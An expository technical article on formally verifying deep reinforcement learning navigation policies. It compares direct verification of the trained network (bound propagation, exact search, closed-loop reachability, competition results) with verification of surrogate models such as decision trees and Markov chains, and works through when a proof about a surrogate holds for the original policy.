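# Does verifying a surrogate model cover the dependability properties of a deep reinforcement learning agent?

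## What are dependability properties and surrogate models?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such networks to control robots, steer cars and plan medical treatment. In these settings, an engineer wants more than a good average score, ideally a proof that the network will never do certain things and will complete its task. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, so many researchers analyse a simpler model instead, called a *surrogate model*. They then need to know which kinds of good behaviour they can check on the surrogate and whether the results also hold for the network.

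### A robot that has to reach a goal

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained neural networks to steer a Turtlebot 3, a small, cheap wheeled research robot, through an arena to a target without a map. The robot has seven laser distance sensors, 30 degrees apart, each with a range of one metre. The *state* consists of nine numbers: the seven sensor readings and the direction and distance of the target. (Strictly, the state is everything that affects what happens next, and the robot observes only part of it. Amir and colleagues use the word for the observation.) The *action* is one of three: go forward, turn left or turn right. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, $\pi: S \to A$. Here the rule is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The trained network that someone intends to deploy is the *original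 policy*.

At each step, this robot's reward is three times the amount by which it has moved closer to the target, minus 0.001, plus 1 if it arrives or minus 1 if it collides. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, discounts later rewards. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2021) uses a closely similar robot and ends an episode when the robot crashes, reaches the goal or gets stuck for 1000 steps or more.

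The robot's actions change what it reads next. Suppose the seven readings, from left to right, are $l_1, \ldots, l_7$ and the robot turns right by 30 degrees. Its next readings are $l_2, \ldots, l_8$, which are six old numbers, each moved one place to the left, and one new one. The policy and the environment affect each other in this way at every step, which engineers call a *closed loop*. Unlike an image classifier, which labels each picture separately, a navigation policy must choose its next action from the situation its last one produced. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, stress that this makes proofs much harder, since safe arrival depends on the cumulative effect of all the decisions along the way.

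### Dependability, old and new

Engineers had worked out what it takes to trust a computer well before any of this. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a paper of 2004 with roots in a committee from 1980, define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They break it into five attributes:

- availability: readiness for correct service
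- reliability: continuity of correct service
- safety: no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment
- integrity: no improper alterations of the system
- maintainability: the ability to undergo modification and repair

They add that systems have these attributes only to a degree and with some probability. They also note that some attributes conflict, such as availability and safety. A robot that halts at every doubtful reading is safer but less available.

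In their scheme, robustness is a secondary attribute, defined as dependability with respect to external faults. Recovery is part of fault tolerance, which is a means of attaining dependability rather than an attribute of it. Resilience is not one of the five attributes either, and Laprie later presented it as a separate framework alongside dependability in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*.

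Researchers who study learned policies list different properties, and their lists vary. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) names safety, robustness and reachability, such as completing a task, but its table of tools has columns only for robustness and safety. Landers and Doryab find that most methods aim at safety and *liveness*, which means that something good eventually happens. They treat robustness and stability as further properties that some applications need. Dong and colleagues define safety, robustness, resilience, recovery and "detection", which measures how soon a disturbance brings the robot into a critical situation. The table below combines the main properties and applies them to the robot. The matches in its last column are loose.

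| Property | What it claims about the robot | Nearest classical attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The robot never hits an obstacle, or does so with at most a stated probability. | Safety |
| Local robustness | For a given set of readings, the robot chooses the same action even if every reading is off by up to, say, two centimetres. | Robustness (secondary) |
| Stability | From any starting point in a stated region around the goal, the robot closes in on the goal and stays there. | Reliability |
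| Resilience | Under disturbance, the robot strays little from a route well clear of obstacles. | Robustness (secondary) |
| Recovery | From a position dangerously close to an obstacle, the robot gets back to a low-risk distance within a few steps. | None; a means, not an attribute |
| Task completion | The robot eventually reaches the goal. | Reliability |

Papers use the same names for different dependability properties. Landers and Doryab call a policy robust at a state $s_0$ if $\pi(s) = \pi(s_0)$ for every state $s$ whose readings each lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of those in $s_0$. This is local robustness, which concerns a single decision. Dong and colleagues define robustness as the share of runs entering a critical situation that still finish without a crash. Marzari and colleagues explain robustness as "resilience to noise", but Dong and colleagues use "resilience" to mean something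 else. A claim that someone has "verified robustness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used.

Local robustness does not guarantee safety, because it only requires that small input noise not change the policy's action. A robot that drives straight at the wall whatever the noise on its sensors is robust in this sense. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still end in a collision, because small errors compound over a long run. For a single decision, safety and robustness can coincide. If an obstacle is dead ahead, "no reading within the noise makes the robot go forward" is both a safety property and a robustness property.

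Of the five classical attributes, availability, integrity and maintainability have no counterpart in the table. This is understandable, because they concern the computer and the organisation around the network, such as whether the machine is running, whether someone has tampered with the stored weights, and whether a technician can fix a fault. But maintainability also matters for a learned policy, because the obvious repair is more training, which can undo what earlier training achieved. Amir and colleagues compared networks that shared a random seed and differed only in how long they had trained, and checked each for endless turning on the spot. They counted 21 cases in which a network lost a property that a less-trained network with the same seed had when the training algorithm was DDQN, and one when it was PPO. A proof about a network is therefore weak evidence about the same network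 after more training.

### Why safety is not enough

A robot can avoid collisions without doing anything useful. Dong and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives in circles, which they call "safe but unacceptable".

Amir and colleagues found such policies among 780 networks they trained, each with a success rate of at least 96% during training. They examined the networks with a verifier, a program that either proves a property of a network or returns an input that violates it. Three of the six checks tested whether the robot would ever drive into an obstacle at the next step when another way was open. The other three tested whether it could enter an endless loop of turns. At least one collision check failed for 752 networks. Of the 28 that passed all the collision checks, 26 could still turn on the spot forever from some set of sensor readings, so only two networks passed everything.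 A network can succeed in 96% of its episodes and still fail these checks because they test whether a violation is possible, not how often it happens.

Dong and colleagues saw a related pattern during training. Early on, the penalty for crashing was so large that the policy explored cautiously and did not reach the goal. Its safety score was high but its mission success rate was low, so anyone who measured only safety would have judged it a good policy.

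Task completion is also hard to check because no finite recording can refute "the robot eventually reaches the goal", since the robot might arrive a minute later. Safety is easier to refute because a single recorded run can show a crash. Amir and colleagues settled for checking for loops, which can show in a finite number of steps that the robot will never arrive. Their policies are deterministic, so a robot that turns on the spot and returns to exactly the same readings will repeat those turns forever. They searched for left-right alternation, which takes two steps, and for full turns, which take twelve steps of 30 degrees. This check is weaker than verifying task completion, since a robot could avoid every such loop and still never reach the goal.

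### What a surrogate replaces

*Direct verification* means proving or refuting a property on the trained network itself, as Amir and colleagues did. Their networks were tiny, and in the worst case the verification effort grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A surrogate avoids that effort by leaving something out, so it makes sense to sort surrogates by what they replace.

Some surrogates replace only the policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's method Viper, as Landers and Doryab describe it, produces a small decision tree that imitates the network by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings until it reaches an action. Viper runs the agent with a first tree, records the states that come up, looks up the network's action in each, and fits a new tree to the enlarged collection. It gives more weight to states in which a bad choice would have serious consequences. A short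 program in a readable language or a smaller network can also imitate the policy. All of these take in the same readings as the original policy and return an action. The usual measure of the imitation is *fidelity*, the share of sampled states in which surrogate and original choose the same action. None of them models the arena, so the analyst still has to supply a model of it to prove anything about collisions over many steps.

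Other surrogates replace the policy and environment with a single model. Dong and colleagues recorded test runs, sorted each moment into a risk level by the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, and counted how often the robot moved from one level to another. The counts give a *Markov chain*, a finite set of states (here, the risk levels) with fixed probabilities of moving between them. An existing probabilistic model checker can then compute, for example, the probability of a crash before the mission ends. Researchers specify such properties in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), a formal language for statements about probabilities over time.

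An even narrower surrogate models only the value of a single property under different test conditions. Its input might be the amount of sensor noise and its output the probability of a crash. Dong and colleagues plot curves like this for noise levels from 0.1 to 2.0, but they derive the values from Markov chains and do not present the curves themselves as models. Still, an engineer who reads off a value between two tested noise levels is using the curve as a surrogate for that one property.

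### Coverage and transfer

The details a surrogate leaves out limit it in two separate ways. They affect *coverage*, which is whether we can state and check a property on the surrogate, and *transfer*, which is whether the result also holds for the original policy.

The Markov chain does not cover local robustness, because that property concerns small changes in sensor readings and the chain has no sensor readings. Recovery failed on the same chain for a different reason. Dong and colleagues could write the property down, but the available model checkers could not compute it.

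Findings about a surrogate may not transfer to the original network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree imitates a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. On the same recorded states, the tree's forces followed the network's fairly closely. But when the tree controlled the cart by itself, it reversed the force at high frequency, while the network's control was smooth. An engineer who checked the tree for rapid reversals would report a fault that the network does not have.

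That error is at least on the cautious side. The dangerous error is a proof that holds for the surrogate but not for the network. Landers and Doryab warn that when a program is synthesised to approximate a network, proving the program safe "is not akin to verifying" the safety of the network. Results can also transfer better for one property than for another. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the decision tree and the network differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the safety properties and by 4.4 points on reaching all targets.

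Dong and colleagues raise the objection about coverage in a 2021 paper that appeared at the robotics conference IROS in 2022. They write of earlier work that builds "equivalent models" to replace a learned policy that "not all dependability properties are covered like our method". Viper's decision trees are the clearest example of what they criticize. They also include a benchmark by Behzadan and Munir, although it is hardly a surrogate for a policy, since it tests collision-avoidance systems against deliberate attempts to crash into them.

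In the objection, "all" has to mean the five properties they define. They introduce dependability as covering reliability, safety, availability and performance, but only safety appears under its own name among the five. The objection has some force against the trees, since Landers and Doryab report checks of correctness, stability and robustness on Viper's trees, but not of resilience or recovery. But local robustness, which is easy to compute on a tree, has no counterpart on the chain, so neither surrogate covers everything the other does. The objection also addresses only coverage, not whether results transfer from the surrogate to the network. Calling a tree "equivalent" assumes that they do, but a tree fitted to a sample of a network's decisions may disagree with the network anywhere outside that sample, and sometimes within it.

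## What can be verified directly on the trained network?

Verifiers work best on a single decision of the network. Whole runs, in which the network acts repeatedly and the environment responds, are much harder to verify, and the tools that attempt this handle only small networks. A surrogate is worth having only for properties that verifiers cannot prove on the network itself.

### One decision at a time

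The simplest check asks whether the policy could choose a forbidden action from some set of inputs. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. It needs the network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $Y$, and the policy violates the property if

$$\exists x \in X : f(x) \in Y,$$

that is, if at least one input in $X$ leads to an output in $Y$. For the Turtlebot, $X$ could be all readings within two centimetres of a given set of readings with an obstacle dead ahead, and $Y$ all outputs in which "forward" has the highest score. No model of the arena comes into it, so engineers can apply tools written for image classifiers to a policy.

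Testing sample readings cannot prove such a property, because $X$ contains infinitely many readings. A network small enough to verify by hand shows how a proof is possible. Its input is one sensor reading, the distance $d$ to the obstacle ahead, and its one neuron computes $h = \max(0, d - 1)$. The function $\max(0, z)$ is called a ReLU and is very common in neural networks. The score for going forward is $2h$, the score for turning is $1.5 - h$, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. Suppose the robot must turn whenever $d$ is between 0.8 and 1.4.

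*Bound propagation* pushes the whole range through the network in one go:

- $d - 1$ is between −0.2 and 0.4, so $h$ is between 0 and 0.4.
- The forward score $2h$ is between 0 and 0.8.
- The turn score $1.5 - h$ is between 1.1 and 1.5.

The lowest turn score is above the highest forward score, so the robot turns at every reading in the range.

If the range extends to 1.6, $h$ can reach 0.6. The forward score can then be as high as 1.2 and the turn score as low as 0.9. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't establish which score is higher. In this case the robot can in fact choose wrongly, because forward scores higher when $2h > 1.5 - h$, which means $h > 0.5$ and therefore $d > 1.5$.

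*Exact search* finds that violation by constraint solving. The solver splits the ReLU into its two cases. If $d \le 1$, then $h = 0$ and turning scores higher, 1.5 to 0. If $d > 1$, then $h = d - 1$, forward scores $2d - 2$ and turning scores $2.5 - d$, so forward scores higher when $d > 1.5$. Some values in the range $d \le 1.6$ meet this condition, so the solver returns a counterexample such as $d = 1.55$, where forward scores 1.1 and turning 0.95. With $d \le 1.4$, neither case has a solution, which again proves that no violation exists.

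Bounds can also overlap when the property holds. If the turn score is instead $0.75 + h$, turning still wins everywhere from 0.8 to 1.4, by at least 0.35. But the bounds put the forward score as high as 0.8 and the turn score as low as 0.75, because they combine the largest $h$ in one score with the smallest $h$ in the other, and no single reading produces both. The usual remedy is to split the range in two. From 0.8 to 1.1, the forward score is at most 0.2 and the turn score at least 0.75. From 1.1 to 1.4, the forward score is at most 0.8 and the turn score at least 0.85. Turning wins in both halves, so it wins over the whole range. Verifiers repeat this splitting as often as needed, a procedure called *branch and bound*. Many also carry each score through the network as a linear function of the inputs instead of an interval, which gives tighter bounds before any splitting.

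*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it proves everything that is true. Plain interval bounds are sound but incomplete, as the false alarm shows. Given unlimited time, exact search is both sound and complete.

### Why the effort explodes

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so $n$ of them give up to $2^n$ combinations. The networks of Amir and colleagues have 32 hidden neurons, which allow about four billion combinations. Solvers usually rule out most of these without checking each one, but no known method does this for every network.

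The problem is NP-hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Marzari and colleagues credit the hardness result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues on the solver Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) includes a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, this clause fails only when $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$. A neuron that computes $\max(0, c - a - b)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. If a network has such a neuron for every clause, and further neurons that detect inputs other than 0 and 1, it can output "no clause failed" only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists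 believe that no program can do that.

### How large the networks can be

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers have improved a great deal on networks that people actually train. Researchers track this progress at VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on standard cloud hardware to compare scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

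The 2025 edition had 25 sets of problems. The smallest networks had a few hundred parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design.

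However, parameter counts can overstate what the tools are able to verify. They describe the problems the designers set, which the tools did not necessarily solve. Some problems for the 138-million-parameter network also allow only a single pixel to change. The designers cut transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, down to two or three layers because full-sized ones are hard to verify.

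The competition's best-known policy is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked the ten standard properties, some checks took days and some never finished. The 2025 rules allowed 116 seconds per check. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on ACAS Xu and on policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Many methods performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the other policies bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

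A single counterexample gives little information about the size of a fault, so some tools compute the whole set of inputs that lead to a forbidden action, which is even harder. On a policy for vertical collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe, which relies partly on sampling, found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%, but without an absolute guarantee. Engineers can use the set of unsafe inputs to decide where the policy needs more training.

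### Whole runs

Multi-step verification checks whether any run from a given set of starting states can reach an unsafe state. This requires a model of the environment.

One approach is to *unroll* the closed loop over $k$ steps. The tool makes one copy of the network per step and links each copy to the next with constraints that describe the environment, which produces one large single-step problem. Unrolling a 32-neuron network over ten steps gives 320 neurons and raises the number of possible cases from $2^{32}$ to $2^{320}$.

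Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, present a tool called Reinfier that lets its user set the depth $k$ and passes the work to existing verifiers. It supports four types of property:

- safety: the agent never takes an undesired action
- liveness: the agent eventually takes a desired action
- local robustness: a small change in the inputs changes the output by no more than a stated amount
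- extreme-value robustness: the output stays within a stated range even when one input is wildly off

In their example of a safety check, the environment is modelled as a single rule: each number in the state rises by at most 0.5 if the action is positive and otherwise falls by at most 0.5. Their definition of local robustness is looser than Landers and Doryab's, which would be too strict for a continuous action such as a steering angle.

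A check of depth $k$ covers only $k$ steps, so "eventually" here means within $k$ steps. A finite run can therefore refute a liveness property. Reinfier can also search for the strictest version of a property that still holds. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network whose output should stay above 0 for all positive inputs. The search might show that the output stays above −5 early in training and above −2 later, so the engineer learns how far the network still is from the target.

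Other tools instead track a set of states step by step. They start with a box that contains every possible starting state, bound the network's actions over that box, compute a new box that contains every possible next state, and repeat. If no box touches the unsafe region, no run does. But each box is usually a little larger than it needs to be, and the excess carries over into the next box.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a robot starts within one metre of the centre line of a corridor, so its offset $x$ is between −1 and 1, and at each step the network steers it back by half its offset, $u = -x/2$. The true offset halves at each step, so after ten steps the robot is within a millimetre of the line. A tool that treats $x$ and $u$ as unrelated adds the range of $u$, −0.5 to 0.5, to the range of $x$ and gets −1.5 to 1.5 after one step. After ten steps, the computed range extends almost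 58 metres to each side. Serious tools avoid much of this growth by recording how the action depends on the state, but Marzari and colleagues note that the bounds still loosen as the number of steps grows.

Some properties involve an order of events, such as "collect the parcel, then reach the goal, and never hit anything". Researchers write these in a temporal logic and translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records which part of the task is done. They then analyse a *product model*, in which each state pairs a state of the environment with a stage of the task. According to Marzari and colleagues, the product can be exponentially larger than the original model. The original is often too large already. For example, rounding each of the Turtlebot's seven laser readings to one of ten levels gives ten million combinations, not counting the direction and distance of the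 target.

### Results on closed loops

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP. Four tools attempted 12 problems in which a network controls a physical system, such as a car or a drone. No network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The set of solved problems was essentially the same as in 2025.

In one problem, which resembles the Turtlebot's task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and end inside a goal region. It makes 30 decisions per run, one every 0.2 seconds. The comparison uses two networks of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states. The table gives the results of three of the tools on this problem and two harder ones.

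| Problem | Hidden neurons | Decisions per run | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | 30 | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | 30 | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
| Drone that climbs to a set height | 3 × 64 | 50 | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Undecided |
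| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 40 | Undecided | No result reported | Undecided |

CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the standard navigation policy as the robust one, although the networks are the same size. How hard a policy is to verify therefore depends a good deal on its training, and anyone who plans to verify a policy can take this into account when training it.

The docking policy also came from reinforcement learning. Its safety rule is a speed limit that becomes stricter as the two spacecraft get closer. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states CORA computed grew uncontrollably, much as in the corridor. JuliaReach obtained a proof only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. Long runs also make proofs difficult. In a pole-balancing problem, the network makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA produced a proof only for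 a starting region with each side cut to 40% of its length.

The navigation policy is easier to verify because it receives the robot's exact position. Verifying the Turtlebot's network in the same way would also require modeling what its seven lasers read at every position in the arena.

Two kinds of function make it possible to verify a network without computing the run step by step. A *Lyapunov function* assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system settles. A *control barrier function* also assigns each state a number, but is used for safety and has a threshold that no safe run can cross. If a verifier proves the right condition for a single step from every state in a suitable region, the guarantee has no time limit. But someone has to find the function, often by training another network, and then verify that network too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these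 methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

VNN-COMP 2025 included nine control tasks of this kind, each with a state of only two to six numbers. In a separate set of problems about a simplified drone, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network that approximates them. A proof about the policy can therefore depend on a surrogate for the environment.

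### Which properties the tools cover

Only three tools in Marzari and colleagues' table verify behaviour over more than one step. All three address safety, none addresses robustness, and two give probabilistic rather than certain guarantees. One of the probabilistic tools handles temporal logic, but it works on an abstracted version of the network. Even this direct method therefore partly relies on a surrogate to verify statements about probabilities over time.

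The competition problems cover more properties than that table suggests, because a deadline makes more of them checkable. The navigation problem is task completion with a six-second deadline. Sasaki and colleagues also include a pendulum that starts at an angle of 1 to 1.175 radians and must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second later. This has the same form as recovery, though they do not call it that, because the system starts outside its permitted range and must return in time. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took no more than five seconds to prove the pendulum property.

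These tools do not measure degree or likelihood. To assess resilience in Dong and colleagues' sense, an engineer would want to know how often a disturbed robot strays from low-risk operation and by how much, but a worst-case verifier can only check whether every run stays within a stated limit. Reinfier's four property types do not include resilience. One closed-loop problem, a simple car, includes a random-looking disturbance, but it never exceeds 0.0001. To compute probabilities, the analyst would need to know how likely each disturbance is and how the environment responds. Marzari and colleagues list uncertain environments and rare events among the open problems.

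Direct verification is also limited for policies with memory, such as recurrent networks, which choose each action from the current reading and an internal record of earlier ones. The verifier should check only records that some real history could produce, but nobody has a practical way to describe the set of such records exactly. Existing tools therefore include impossible records and may report violations that can never occur.

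### Timing and rounding

The pendulum problem also shows how much a verdict depends on how the machine around the network is modelled. Three tools proved the property, but the fourth, immrax, found a violation. The problem specifies that the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds, whereas immrax models it as reacting continuously. With continuous feedback, the pendulum arrives too late from one corner of the starting region. Both verdicts are correct for the system each tool modelled, so an engineer has to check which version is closer to the real one.

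A similar problem arises in the network's arithmetic. Proofs usually concern exact real numbers, but computers round to a limited number of digits, so the result of a formula can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In standard double precision with rounding downwards, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because it loses the 1 in the first addition. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

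For most decisions this hardly matters. In the one-neuron network above, turning scores 0.3 higher than going forward at $d = 1.4$, a gap far larger than an ordinary rounding error. But at $d = 1.5$ both scores are exactly 1, so even the smallest error could determine which action is chosen.

Such cases came up at VNN-COMP 2025, where the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, 51 results that had counted as proofs by NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT became errors, while all of α,β-CROWN's proofs stood. The 51 properties may well be true in exact arithmetic, but in each case the network comes so close to a violation that a proof about real numbers gives little assurance to whoever deploys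 it.

Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, account for rounding in their bounds. A more thorough approach is to verify the program that runs the network, using the computer's own arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. Without an added model of the mathematical library, CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also 121 false alarms. In the same setting, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, made no mistakes, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks.

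## When does a proof about a surrogate hold for the original policy?

Whether a proof about a surrogate holds for the original policy depends on how closely the two are related. A relation *preserves* a property if the original has the property whenever the surrogate does. The relations below range from identical behaviour to agreement in most of the states the original visits. Usually, weaker relations are easier to establish for a real network but preserve fewer properties.

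### Identical behaviour

Two models are *bisimilar* if each can match every step of the other and they remain bisimilar afterwards. For Markov chains, the probabilities must also match. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) defines this for chains whose states have labels such as "crash" or "goal". A *probabilistic bisimulation* groups the states so that any two states in a group have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group. Merging each group into a single state gives a smaller chain with the same behaviour.

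Suppose a robot in the middle of a corridor drifts to the left wall with probability 0.3, drifts to the right wall with probability 0.2 and otherwise reaches its goal. From beside either wall, it crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the middle. The two wall states behave alike, so an analyst can merge them into one state, "near a wall", which the robot enters from the middle with probability 0.5. If $c$ is the probability of an eventual crash from the middle, the full chain and the merged chain both give

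$$c = 0.5\,(0.1 + 0.9c),$$

so $c = 1/11$, or about 9.1%.

Probabilistic bisimulation preserves every property that PCTL can express. Ordinary bisimulation, without probabilities, preserves properties such as "wherever the robot goes, it can still get back to its charger". Both kinds of property are *branching-time*, meaning they concern a state and all the futures that could follow from it. In both chains for the corridor, for example, the robot has at least an 80% chance of reaching the goal from every state in which it has not yet crashed.

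For Markov chains, no relation weaker than bisimulation preserves all of PCTL. According to *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011), two states in such a chain satisfy the same PCTL formulas exactly when they are bisimilar. An engineer who cares about only one property may not need so strict a relation, as *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) points out for the probability of reaching a given state. Weak bisimulation, which can skip uneventful steps, preserves PCTL formulas that don't refer to the next step. But a surrogate that skips steps can't be used to check recovery within five steps, because the number of steps isn't preserved.

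The match has to be exact, which is difficult in practice. If the robot crashes with probability 0.1001 at the right wall and 0.1 at the left, the two wall states are no longer bisimilar. A decision tree fitted to a network will hardly ever match it exactly. Sorting moments into risk levels by distance from the nearest obstacle usually fails too, because a robot heading for a wall and one driving alongside it can be in the same level but have different chances of crashing.

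### A surrogate that allows more

A surrogate can also be useful if it allows everything the original does and more. One way to show this is a *simulation*, in which the surrogate can match every step of the original, but the original need not match every step of the surrogate. Every run of the original is then also a run of the surrogate.

For the Turtlebot, such a surrogate could be the rule "if an obstacle is less than 30 centimetres ahead, turn left or right; otherwise do anything". To establish the relation, an engineer needs to prove only one single-step property of the network, that it never goes forward when an obstacle is that close. Then, if no run allowed by the rule ends in a collision, no run of the network does either.

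In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set of its possible runs, or traces. A *trace property* is a requirement on each run separately, and a system satisfies it if every run does. Removing runs therefore cannot make the system violate it. If the surrogate's runs include all of the original policy's runs, a proof that no surrogate run reaches a bad state also holds for the original.

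A proof that every run eventually reaches the goal also holds for the network, although this is seldom useful. The rule above allows the robot to turn on the spot forever, so the surrogate fails the property even if the network always reaches the goal. Allowing more behaviours in a surrogate makes it easier to show that it includes the network's behaviour, but harder to prove that all its runs make progress.

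A proof that some run of the surrogate reaches the goal does not transfer to the original policy. The surrogate rule allows a run straight to the goal, but the network may never make that run. It may turn on the spot instead, as some of Amir and colleagues' networks could.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. One of their examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Slow runs are acceptable if there are enough quick ones, so removing the quick ones can break the requirement. The same applies to resilience measured as an average over runs. Suppose half the surrogate's runs spend no time near obstacles and half spend ten steps there, for an average of five. The original may make only the ten-step runs, which raises the average to ten. But "every run recovers within five steps" is a trace property, so it does transfer.

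An upper bound on the crash probability can transfer to the original policy if the analyst allows for the worst case. When a surrogate leaves the choice of action open in some states, a model checker can compute the highest crash probability over all possible choices. The original policy makes one of these choices in each such state, so its crash probability cannot be higher.

A crash found on the surrogate may be a false alarm, because the original policy may never make the run that leads to it. The analyst therefore has to replay the run on the original network. Direct verification can also raise false alarms when its boxes of possible states grow too large. Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods for verifying policies analyse an abstraction of the loop between policy and environment, so the difference between direct and surrogate verification is partly one of degree.

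An ordinary decision tree gives a single action for each state, so it includes the network's behaviour only if the two always agree. To include that behaviour when they disagree, each leaf would have to list every action the network takes in that leaf's region. If a surrogate instead allows only some of the original's behaviour, as a collection of recorded test runs does, any crash in it is real, but the absence of crashes does not prove that the original never crashes.

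### Actions that are close everywhere

Some policies output a number, such as a speed or a steering angle. The surrogate may then choose a slightly different number in almost every state and still be a good imitation. Suppose the two actions never differ by more than $\delta$ in any state. Start both policies in the same state, and let $e_t$ be the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps. Its growth depends on three sensitivity constants:

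- $L_s$: how much the next state can change per unit of change in the current state, with the action held fixed
- $L_a$: how much the next state can change per unit of change in the action, with the current state held fixed
- $L_\pi$: how much the original policy's action can change per unit of change in the state

After $t$ steps, the two runs are in states a distance $e_t$ apart. The original policy would itself choose different actions in these two states, by up to $L_\pi e_t$. The surrogate's imperfect imitation adds up to $\delta$. The actions therefore differ by at most $L_\pi e_t + \delta$, which gives

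$$e_{t+1} \le L_s e_t + L_a(L_\pi e_t + \delta) = K e_t + L_a\delta, \qquad K = L_s + L_a L_\pi.$$

Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most $K$ and adds at most $L_a\delta$. Since $e_0 = 0$, the gap after $t$ steps is at most $L_a\delta\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{t-1})$, or

$$e_t \le L_a\,\delta\,\frac{K^t - 1}{K - 1}.$$

If $K = 1$, the bound is simply $t L_a \delta$.

For example, a robot that moves along a line and sets its speed in metres per second ten times a second follows $s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.1a_t$, so $L_s = 1$ and $L_a = 0.1$. If the policy changes the speed by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of distance, then $L_\pi = 1$ and $K = 1.1$. If the surrogate's speed is also always within 0.05 metres per second of the original's, the bound on the gap is about 0.08 metres after 10 steps (one second) and 5.8 metres after 50 steps (five seconds).

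A proof about the surrogate transfers to the original policy only if the safety margin it guarantees is larger than this drift. If the surrogate provably stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle, the original is safe through step 11, where the drift bound is 9.3 centimetres. At step 12 the bound is 10.7 centimetres, so the proof no longer applies. Similarly, a proof that the surrogate reaches a goal by a deadline transfers only if the surrogate ends up inside the goal region by more than the drift.

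The bound can be far too pessimistic, because $L_\pi$ measures how strongly the policy reacts but not in which direction. Two policies for this robot have the same constants:

- With $\pi(s) = s$, the robot drives away from the centre. If the surrogate is always 0.05 too fast, the gap grows exactly as the formula predicts.
- With $\pi(s) = -s$, the robot drives back to the centre. Each step shrinks the existing gap to 0.9 of its size and adds at most 0.005 metres, so the gap never exceeds 5 centimetres.

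If an analyst can show that the policy and environment together shrink differences in this way, safety can transfer without a time limit. Stability also transfers, but the original policy is only certain to settle within 5 centimetres of where the surrogate does.

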